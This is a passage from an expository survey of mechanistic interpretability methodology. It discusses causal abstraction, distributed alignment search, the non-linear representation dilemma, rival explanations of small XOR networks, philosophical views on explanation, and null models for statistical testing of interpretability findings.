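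Even with a perfect score, the activation might hold x and y separately, before the network has added them, since this would also give an output of 12. The researcher could test this by looking for a smaller part of the activation that holds x alone. If swapping that part gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the network had stored the two numbers and not their sum.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies these distinctions to GPT-2 small on the task of adding three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of different algorithms across the model's layers, because a layer may hold the three numbers separately, the sum of one pair, or the total. The paper uses this example to show problems with algorithms that only partly fit a network.

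### Learning where the variables are

A swap can also fail because the researcher has copied the wrong activations. The variable might be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to deal with this. The method has four steps:

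1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions to assign to each variable of the algorithm.
2. Rotate the layer's activations into new coordinates, swap the assigned coordinates between runs, and rotate the result back.
3. Compare the network's output with the output of the algorithm after the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
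4. Measure the IIA of the best rotation.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for rotation with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the pair of inputs by 20° to get two hidden values, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. It is correct on all four inputs. Take "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source. If the first hidden value stood for p, copying it from the source into the base should change the output to "true". But the hidden values become 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to only 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we first undo the 20° rotation, the new first coordinate is exactly p, and copying it gives the right output.

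They then trained a small network on a task from developmental psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the best setting, DAS found a rotation of the first layer with an IIA of 100% for this algorithm, while the best alignment with groups of neurons reached 73%. Another algorithm, in which the intermediate variable stores only the first object, scored about 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no task. The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

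Geiger and colleagues also checked for the ambiguity in the addition example. They trained a second rotation to find the first object inside the part that supposedly holds "the first pair matches", and it did no better than chance. The network had apparently stored the relation without the objects. They got a different result with BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "a man is talking to someone in a taxi". DAS found a part of BERT's activations with an IIA of 100% for the relation between the two words, but this part divided almost perfectly into one representation of each word. The swaps therefore gave no evidence that BERT had already computed the relation there.

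As a further check, they ran DAS on networks with random weights. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when a layer had far more neurons than the 16 numbers in the input, because a large random network has many more directions to search. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence that a network implements an algorithm when the layer is large.

### The triviality argument

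The worry that a clever enough mapping could find any algorithm anywhere predates this research. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose one alternates between states A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, p₁ to p₄. If p₁ and p₃ count as A, and p₂ and p₄ count as B, the rock goes through A, B, A and B, as the machine does. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

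David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that such mappings cover only what the object happened to do. He argued that an object implements a machine only if it would also have made the machine's other transitions had it been in other states. He added that the machine's states should have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. Causal abstraction meets both requirements because researchers test what happens when they change one variable and leave the others alone.

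Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this isn't enough if the alignment map can be any invertible function. In that case, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Their definition covers interchange interventions, in which the swapped values come from other runs. The proof makes five assumptions:

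- *Countable inputs*: one could list all the inputs in a sequence, as one can with texts made of tokens.
- *No lost information*: different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- *Reachable outputs*: in every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- *Enough room*: the network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
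- *Success*: the network solves the task.

The network that adds three numbers illustrates the proof. The alignment map translates each activation into new coordinates, and the researcher swaps one coordinate and translates back. If nothing is swapped, translating back restores the original activation. Since no two inputs share an activation, we can choose the coordinates so that each one identifies the complete input.

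Suppose we swap one coordinate from the run on (4, 5, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces the resulting combination, so we are free to decide which activation it translates back into. We can choose an activation that makes the network output 12 to show that it adds x and y first, or one that makes it output 15 to show that it adds y and z first. Such activations exist because every output is reachable. There are uncountably many of them and only countably many swaps, so each swap can have its own activation and the map stays invertible.

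The map is in effect a table of the algorithm's answers to every possible swap. The network has to turn the chosen activation into an output, but it never needs to compute the intermediate sum. Sutter and colleagues prove that, assuming unlimited numerical precision, transformers almost surely lose no information about the input at initialisation. They acknowledge that the assumptions about lost information and reachable outputs fail in some networks.

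### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained maps of different complexity. The most flexible were reversible neural networks, which can transform activations in complicated, nonlinear ways.

On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the last layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a flexible map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The conclusion that the network has the two comparisons only in its early layers would therefore depend on using linear maps. A flexible map even reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. For the algorithm that stores the first object, the IIA stayed near 50% with every map, although the activations seemed to contain that information. Sutter and colleagues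 think their maps were not powerful enough in this case.

They also tried an algorithm for the indirect-object task. Its one intermediate variable records whether the two names come in the same order both times, and the algorithm uses this to pick the name. They aligned it with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The alignment worked for every model, although only those with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task. When the models had random weights, the alignment reached 100% at every size.

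The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these random models. The results on them are separate evidence that flexible maps can supply what a network lacks. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage. Simpler maps reached this level only later, and the score of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

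In a further experiment, the test sentences used different names from the training sentences for the map, and the IIA was low. This suggests that the map had learned which activations produce particular names and had not found a general variable for their order. A random split of the sentences would not reveal this, because the same names appear in both halves.

### Which maps should count

Sutter and colleagues describe the choice of map as a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, their conclusions depend on the linear representation hypothesis, and they may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. If they allow any map, they learn nothing from a perfect IIA. They also have no principled way to set a limit between these extremes. Researchers never settled a similar dispute about how complex a probe may be. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using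 linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations.

Linear maps track a model's performance, but this does not fully justify using them. Sutter and colleagues point out that the IIA of a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite an exception to linearity in small recurrent networks, which store a sequence of symbols by using the size of a vector to mark each symbol's position, but say they know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a variable of an algorithm non-linearly.

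They respond by distinguishing whether a network implements an algorithm from whether the algorithm explains the network's behaviour. They define implementation relative to a class of admissible maps, and they are inclined to accept even the class of all maps. A researcher with such a map could control the network exactly as the algorithm says and change one variable without disturbing the others. They therefore accept that networks implement a great many algorithms, but deny that every one of them is a good explanation.

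Geiger, Harding and Icard want an explanation to help predict new cases. Suppose a child can say whether two pairs of pictures are alike when the pictures show shapes and faces. If she does this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the judgements, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A map that is just a table of answers gives no such prediction. They expect predictions to hold when the parts that carry the variables are "native to how the system works". They cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found that locating variables helped predict a model's answers on variants of a task.

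This standard is reasonable, and the failure with new names shows how to apply it. But the standard makes the choice of map depend on the purpose of the explanation and on which new cases the researcher tries. Geiger, Harding and Icard also remark that Sutter and colleagues found the necessary maps strikingly hard to learn, but that is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. Flexible maps for the other algorithms were easy enough to learn that they worked on untrained networks.

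The choice of which maps to allow also affects what a network represents. Suppose an activation represents x + y because it plays the role of x + y in an algorithm that the network implements. If all maps are allowed, the same activation also plays the role of y + z in another algorithm, so it would represent y + z too. Restricting the maps rules out many of these extra representations.

Geiger, Harding and Icard show how strange the remaining translations can be with a circuit that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One part of the circuit records whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part records whether the second pair matches, but one can work this out by comparing the final answer with the first part. That is enough to translate the circuit into the obvious algorithm.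 However, to set "the first pair matches" to false under this translation, one must also rewrite the second part so that it answers true whenever the objects in the second pair differ. The judgement is then represented by a way of altering the circuit rather than by an activation.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. They treat two descriptions of an algorithm as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If a small model and a large one were equivalent on a task, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to both.

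Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva generate variants of the two models they compare. They alter components outside a model's circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then test whether the model's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other model's, measuring closeness by how accurately a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other.

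Each round has two comparisons, one starting from each model, and s counts how often a model's own variant is closer. After n rounds, the score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which averages one win per round and gives a score of 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, there are two wins per round and the score is 0.

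Sun and Toneva first tested the score on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Across 100 variants of each program, models that ran the same program had high scores. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. It therefore reflects broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

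They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, but the average between families was 0.13. Some pairs did not fit the pattern. For example, Pythia-160M was similar to GPT-2 medium, and Sun and Toneva can only speculate about why.

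Researchers who use this approach don't need to propose an algorithm, but they still face the earlier difficulties. They need to know a model's circuit before they can alter the components outside it, so an incomplete circuit could lead them to change the algorithm by accident. The similarity measure is also linear, so two networks that implement the same algorithm with differently curved representations could get a low score.

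Sun and Toneva's theory also shows the problem with allowing all maps. They define the "interpretive compression" of an algorithm as the largest distance between any two of its implementations. If an algorithm's description is very loose about the steps or the maps, its implementations differ greatly, so its compression is high. They prove that the distance between two algorithms is at most the sum of their compressions, the distance between the models' representations, and some error terms. If the compressions are large, this bound is too high to be useful, however similar the two models' activations are.

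### Whether explanation by parts is reductionist

Some critics doubt that researchers should look for such algorithms at all. In their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is a reductionist approach to systems too complex for it. They say that years of work on neurons and circuits have produced little of practical use, and that researchers should not expect to compress an enormous model into a short account of its mechanism. They recommend working from the top down, starting with representations spread over many neurons.

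Philosophers of mechanism reject the label "reductionist" because their explanations cover both the parts and how they are organised, and so always involve at least two levels. Kästner and Crook's strategy includes recomposition as well as decomposition. The clock algorithm fits this account well, because its angles and circles are patterns across many neurons and no single neuron adds the two numbers. DAS similarly looks for variables spread over a whole layer. If reductionism means explaining a network one neuron at a time, much of this research is not reductionist.

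The reply is less effective against the claim about compression. An algorithm is a useful explanation because it omits most of what happens in the network, which is possible only if those details make little difference to the behaviour. The clearest successes are small networks that researchers trained on a single task with a known solution. The theory of mechanisms does not guarantee that a large language model has a short algorithm for giving advice or writing an essay. Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee one either, since a map that works as a table of answers may be far longer than the algorithm it supports.

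Researchers who work from the top down still need the tests in this section. Suppose a researcher finds a direction for honesty and makes a model more truthful by strengthening it. This is good evidence that the direction is causally relevant, and it may be all that someone who wants to control the model needs. But if the researcher says that the model checks whether a statement is true before deciding whether to assert it, they are making a claim about an algorithm. If that claim is true, swapping the result of the check between two statements will change what the model asserts without changing its other judgements about them.

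## The claim that an explanation is the right one

More than one algorithm may pass every test that a researcher has run, yet researchers still write about "the circuit" for a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) collected such phrases from six papers as a sign that researchers assume explanations are unique. They then tested whether the field's own standards guarantee this.

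The term identifiability comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards in use. Two explanations conflict, as defined here, if they simplify the same behaviour in the same way but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A description of a whole circuit therefore does not conflict with a description of one head inside it.

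### Searching a network exhaustively

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough that they could check a very large share of the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They searched this network for explanations in two directions.

In the circuit-first search, they ran every subgraph as its own network, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates. They chose a threshold that divides a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, then checked that some gate computes that neuron's value from the values of the earlier neurons. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

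The algorithm-first search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry their intermediate variables. A mapping counted as perfect if its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%. Even after mappings subsumed by others were discarded, 159 perfect mappings remained, including some for each algorithm.

These counts include many near-duplicates. A perfect circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a second perfect circuit, and the whole network is one of the 85. Two interpretations may also differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. There are therefore some serious rivals, but far fewer than the totals.

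### Two accounts of the same neurons

For a second XOR network of the same shape, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. It has two neurons in each hidden layer, numbered here 1 and 2 in the first layer and 3 and 4 in the second. Two of the interpretations are these:

| Part | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 unless both inputs are 1 | 1 only if both inputs are 0 |
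| Neuron 2 | 1 only if both inputs are 0 | 1 unless both inputs are 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 only if neuron 1 is 1 and neuron 2 is 0 | 0 only if neuron 2 is 1 and neuron 1 is 0 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 if neuron 1 or neuron 2 is 1 | 1 only if neuron 2 is 1 and neuron 1 is 0 |
| Output | The opposite of neuron 3 | The same as neuron 4 |

When the inputs are 0 and 1, neuron 1 is 1 and neuron 2 is 0 on the first account, so neuron 3 is 0 and the output is 1. On the second account, neuron 1 is 0 and neuron 2 is 1, so neuron 4 is 1 and the output is again 1. Both accounts also give the right output for the other three pairs of inputs.

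The accounts disagree about neurons 1 and 2 because each has at least three levels of activation. Neuron 1 is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. If the neuron counts as on above a low threshold, it computes "not both", but with a high threshold it computes "neither". Méloux and colleagues allowed only two values per neuron in their descriptions, and that choice produces this part of the conflict. "The number of inputs that are 1" would describe the neuron better than either gate.

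The conflict over the output is about the network itself. On the first account, the output depends on neuron 3 and neuron 4 does nothing, while on the second their roles are reversed. A researcher could test this by giving neuron 3 its value from a run with two equal inputs and neuron 4 its value from a run with unequal ones. The first account predicts an output of 0 and the second an output of 1. Both accounts passed because the criterion for interpretations covers only combinations of activations that occur in ordinary runs.

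### Swapping two variables at once

The algorithm-first search still leaves rival explanations, even though it uses interventions. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them passed. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both are". The second neuron in the first hidden layer carries "not both", but "at least one" can be located in either the first neuron or the third, each with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

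The published scores come from swapping one variable at a time. We can work out from them that both locations would fail a slightly harder test. Suppose we run the network on the inputs (0, 0) but give the second and third neurons their values from a run on (0, 1). If the third neuron carries "at least one", both variables are now true, and the output should be 1.

However, we get the same state if we run the network on (0, 1) and give only the first neuron its value from (0, 0). If the first neuron carries "at least one", this single swap should produce 0, and the network does output 0 because that location also had a perfect score. The third neuron therefore fails the double swap, and the same argument with the two neurons exchanged rules out the first neuron.

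Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA does not fully implement causal abstraction, which also covers double swaps. These two rival explanations passed because the test was weak. But a stronger test does not necessarily leave exactly one explanation, and in this case it rules out both.

### From toy networks to large ones

Méloux and colleagues repeated their searches on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the densest circuits were too numerous to check. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

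The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, though there was no significant further change after four. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently. This gives some hope that language models, which do many things with the same components, will also have fewer explanations. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

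They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons each, three layers of three neurons each, and an output. They could not search the whole network exhaustively, so they searched only the part from the first three-neuron layer to the output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these, joined to the intact earlier layers, is a valid circuit for the whole network. The result shows that a larger network can have many valid circuits, but the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks.

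It is hard to say how far this extends to language models. XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has to work on a large set of sentences, and it was more faithful than even very large random subgraphs. But Méloux and colleagues required a perfect match, which that circuit does not achieve, and more candidates can meet a looser standard.

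Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. Researchers have also found rival explanations without searching exhaustively. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two groups that studied the same algorithmic task, in papers published in 2023 and 2024, and gave contradictory explanations of the same model that both appeared valid.

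### The realist case

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism, because it aims to discover the one true algorithm behind a behaviour. Realists have a good reply to the XOR results. A trained network is a fixed function, so every intervention on it has a definite outcome. If two explanations predict different outcomes, at most one is right, whether or not anyone has run the experiment. Finding rival explanations then shows only that researchers need more tests.

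Ayonrinde and Jaburi build realism into their definition of the field, which they set out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A valid explanation has to meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: it concerns the network itself, and not the larger system around it, such as the method for choosing a token from the network's probabilities.
- *Ontic*: the things it refers to really exist in the network. An explanation of why a pen fell that involves a push from the aether describes a chain of causes, but it fails this condition if there is no aether.
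- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough.
- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that a test could refute.

These conditions alone do not settle which account is right in the XOR case. Both accounts in the table concern the network, describe a chain of steps and make testable predictions, but whether they are ontic is in dispute. A complete record of the network's arithmetic on a given input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "straightforward explanation", meets all four conditions but explains very little.

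The realism of *A Mathematical Philosophy* depends on the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" if it matches the ur-explanation at each step, as shown by how closely its intermediate values match the activations in each layer. This is stricter than the circuit faithfulness that Wang and colleagues measured, which compares only outputs.

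The paper argues that ur-explanations exist by adapting Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument for scientific theories. Putnam argued that physicists' theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were far from true. The paper argues similarly that networks do so well on new data that they must have learned something of the real structure of the world. It then applies the argument to researchers' explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations in every layer, and the activations pass Harding's tests for representation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were wrong. The paper also concludes that the ur-explanation is unique.

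The second step is weaker than the first. The two XOR accounts both predict the pattern of 0s and 1s in every layer, given their own thresholds, yet they cannot both be right about the output. With so few inputs and so many gates to choose from, it is not surprising that a wrong account can predict this well. The argument becomes more convincing as the explanation predicts more varied cases, especially the results of interventions that were not used to find it. Even then, it supports only the claim that the explanation is approximately true, which can hold for several explanations at once.

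The paper also accepts that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do. It cites Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". So a realist can claim at most that there is one correct account for a given scale and purpose. Realists can make even this claim about a particular circuit, and call it "the circuit", only after researchers have searched for rival accounts and ruled them out.

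### Whether explanatory virtues would choose a winner

For cases where several valid explanations remain, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw the list from several traditions in the philosophy of science and consider the most important virtues to be simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

*Simplicity* has three measures. Parsimony counts the entities an explanation refers to, conciseness is the length of its description in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that an SAE trained to minimize description length instead of the number of active latents avoids unwanted feature splitting and gives a unique set of features. If so, the choice of measure can give a unique answer to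 a problem that otherwise lacks one, though the answer is unique only relative to that measure.

*Fruitfulness* is the probability that an explanation E gives to data that were not available when researchers devised it. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change to it would increase

log P(x | E) − k(E),

where x is the data that it was meant to explain and k is a measure of complexity. This penalises explanations that someone has patched to fit awkward cases.

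In the XOR case, both accounts fit the data perfectly, so the probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Only −k(E) remains, which means hardness to vary reduces to simplicity.

Preferring simpler explanations rules out some rivals. One of the four formulas that passed for the second network first computes XOR and then checks again that at least one input is 1, which is unnecessary. But simplicity gives no reason to prefer either of the two locations for "at least one", because each uses a single neuron.

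Parsimony also doesn't distinguish between the accounts in the table, since each needs three hidden neurons to produce the output. Any difference in length depends on the convention that a neuron's higher activations count as 1. Under that convention, the second account may look more concise because its output neuron copies a value, while the first account's output neuron reverses one. If we count the lower activations of neuron 3 as 1 instead, the first account also ends with a copy. This relabeling doesn't change the network, so the difference in length gives no information about it.

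Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation. They ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

Fruitfulness is more useful, because new data can include the results of new interventions. The result of the test that sets neurons 3 and 4 to values from different runs would count against at least one account. Fruitfulness could therefore settle the case, but researchers would need to run another experiment on the network.

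Two of the other virtues might help in larger networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value explanations that unify many observations and explanations that appeal to general laws, and they think most current methods neglect both. If an attention head takes part in ten tasks, a description of its role has to fit all ten, which should rule out many descriptions that fit only one.

They also recommend compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a proof that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation makes the proof short and the guaranteed accuracy close to the real one. For XOR, one can check all four pairs of inputs, so an explanation adds little. Nobody yet knows how to make the method informative for much larger networks.

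### Pluralism about decompositions

Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a "One True Decomposition". They quote surveys of the field that describe its goal as finding "the true, disentangled features" or cutting networks "at their joints". These phrases imply that a network has one natural division into parts, regardless of what a researcher wants to explain.

Williams and colleagues draw their main argument from biology. Scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. A neuron's firing is a single activity in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. They defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models that divide a system differently and serve different aims. A researcher who wants to control a neural network's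 outputs may need to divide it differently from one who wants to detect deception.

This view changes how researchers should regard some apparent failures, such as feature splitting. Splitting is a problem if there is one correct dictionary, but otherwise a small dictionary with broad latents and a large one with narrower latents can both be useful. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers who state their assumptions can more easily tell real obstacles from problems that their own framework has created.

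Pluralism works best for compatible explanations, such as those of a head and of the circuit that contains it. The two XOR accounts are at the same level and have the same purpose, and they imply different results for a possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the type of simplification in advance so that one could not appeal to pluralism to explain away the conflicts they found.

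Pluralists can still reject an explanation that makes false predictions, and Williams and colleagues want to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But pluralists cannot treat a difference between two decompositions as evidence in itself that one is wrong. When two SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, a pluralist has to show whether the dictionaries are compatible descriptions of the network or at least one reflects an accident of training.

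### Explanations judged by their use

Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. They can point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which, as Méloux and colleagues note, posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. In their reply about patching illusions, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues similarly pointed out that their explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate a model's behaviour.

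*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops a more exact version of pragmatism. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model used to answer questions about the network. Researchers should state which questions the surrogate must answer, how much weight each question has, what form the surrogate may take, and how they will measure its errors. The two accounts of the XOR network in the table are equally good if the questions concern only its ordinary outputs, but at least one will lead to wrong answers if the questions include the effects of setting neurons 3 and 4 separately. A pragmatist who asks enough questions can therefore reject many of the explanations that a realist would call false.

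The paper also distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification, where many models fit the same data, mainly affects probes and SAEs, and researchers can reduce it by restricting the form an explanation may take. Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods such as ablation and requires more targeted interventions.

Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn to what it called "pragmatic interpretability". It moved from aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical problems where it could measure progress. One advantage of this policy is that a team can find out whether a method helps with a task without first settling which decomposition is correct. The policy also favours simple methods when they work as well as elaborate ones.

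Pragmatists give up the claim that their explanation describes how the network produces its behaviour. They also lose a reason to trust it in new situations. *The Dead Salmons* warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. Someone who uses the first XOR account to predict ordinary outputs will never make a mistake. But if the second account is correct, they will wrongly predict that removing neuron 4 changes nothing.

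## The claim that a finding is more than chance and holds beyond the cases tested

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, for a difference between viewing photographs and rest. Sixteen voxels showed a difference at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

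A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. In 8,064 tests at p < 0.001, chance alone should produce about eight passes. Bennett and colleagues also required at least three neighbouring voxels to pass. This helps little, because standard processing smooths the image, so neighbours tend to pass or fail together. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold.

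They used two kinds of correction. One controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of getting even one false positive in the whole set of tests. The other controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Both were available in all the major software packages, but in a later journal article on the salmon, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that only 74% of the 260 relevant brain-scanning studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple tests.

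### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" for cases where researchers run a complete analysis on a system that they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. The interpretable SAE latents from random transformers are one example, and the algorithms that researchers aligned with untrained networks are another. The paper argues that an explanation is a statistical estimate, because researchers infer it from a limited record of a network's activity. They should therefore report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. The paper distinguishes four failures:

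- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. For example, no single direction can describe weekdays that a network stores on a circle.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR networks.
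- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: the researcher measures one thing and reports another. For example, a probe shows that sentiment is linearly decodable, and the researcher reports that the network computes it.

More data mainly reduces estimation error. The XOR explanations had already passed the tests on all four possible inputs, so more examples could not have distinguished between them.

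The paper illustrates two of the failures with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the activations for each sentence were averaged over its tokens. The analysis tested whether each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05, and a simple probe also classified sentiment better than chance.

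A researcher who tests many correlations should expect some to pass by chance. Suppose the researcher tests 50 components in each of 12 layers at a threshold of p < 0.05. If none of the 600 correlations is real, about 30 will still pass, and the researcher could report any of them as a sentiment direction. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each correlation would need p < 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, is less strict. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × k/600, where k is its place in the list, and accepts that correlation and all those before it. A p-value of 0.0008 would fail the Bonferroni correction but pass this procedure if it were tenth in the list.

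Neither correction explains the probe's success. Even a random network tends to give a word such as "awful" similar activations wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn which words signal a bad review. The activations do contain this information, but the network has not learned to compute anything from it, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

### Choosing a null model

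A null model helps separate what training produced from what was there anyway. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B null networks, and counts how many of the null networks score at least as high. If r of them do, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 null networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest p possible with 100 null networks is 1/101, which may not be small enough. For example, a researcher who tests each of 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs p < 0.05/12, which requires at least 240 null networks.

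*The Dead Salmons* lists several kinds of null model. Each answers a different question, depending on what it preserves.

| Null model | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Would the method find this in any network of this design? |
| Random layers with trained token vectors | Also what the token vectors learned | Do the trained layers add anything? |
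| One layer random | What the other layers learned | Does the finding depend on what this layer learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | The distances and angles between activations | Do the original axes, such as single neurons, matter? |
| Early checkpoint (a copy saved early in training) | The effects of early training | Does the finding appear only once the network has learned the behaviour? |
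| Shuffled labels | The activations | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |

A null model can test a claim only if it removes the property the claim is about. Rotating the activations doesn't affect how well a newly trained linear probe can do, so it cannot test a claim about linear decodability. But it can test a claim that single neurons are special. If randomly chosen axes are as easy to interpret as neurons, the neurons are not special in that respect.

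The paper then compares trained BERT with 100 random versions of it. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every trained layer, but no trained layer significantly outperformed the random networks, although the advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. Individual words reveal so much about sentiment that the trained layers have little room to improve on the random ones, so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT fails to compute sentiment. A better test would use a property that a linear probe can't read from the words alone.

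The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. Its null model kept the trained token vectors and randomised the layers after them. A probe on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe after the random layers still explained about 38%. Probes did slightly better after the trained layers than after the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The trained layers therefore almost certainly add something, but the effect is small despite the tiny p-value, and most of what the probe reads was already in the token vectors.

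### False discoveries among SAE latents

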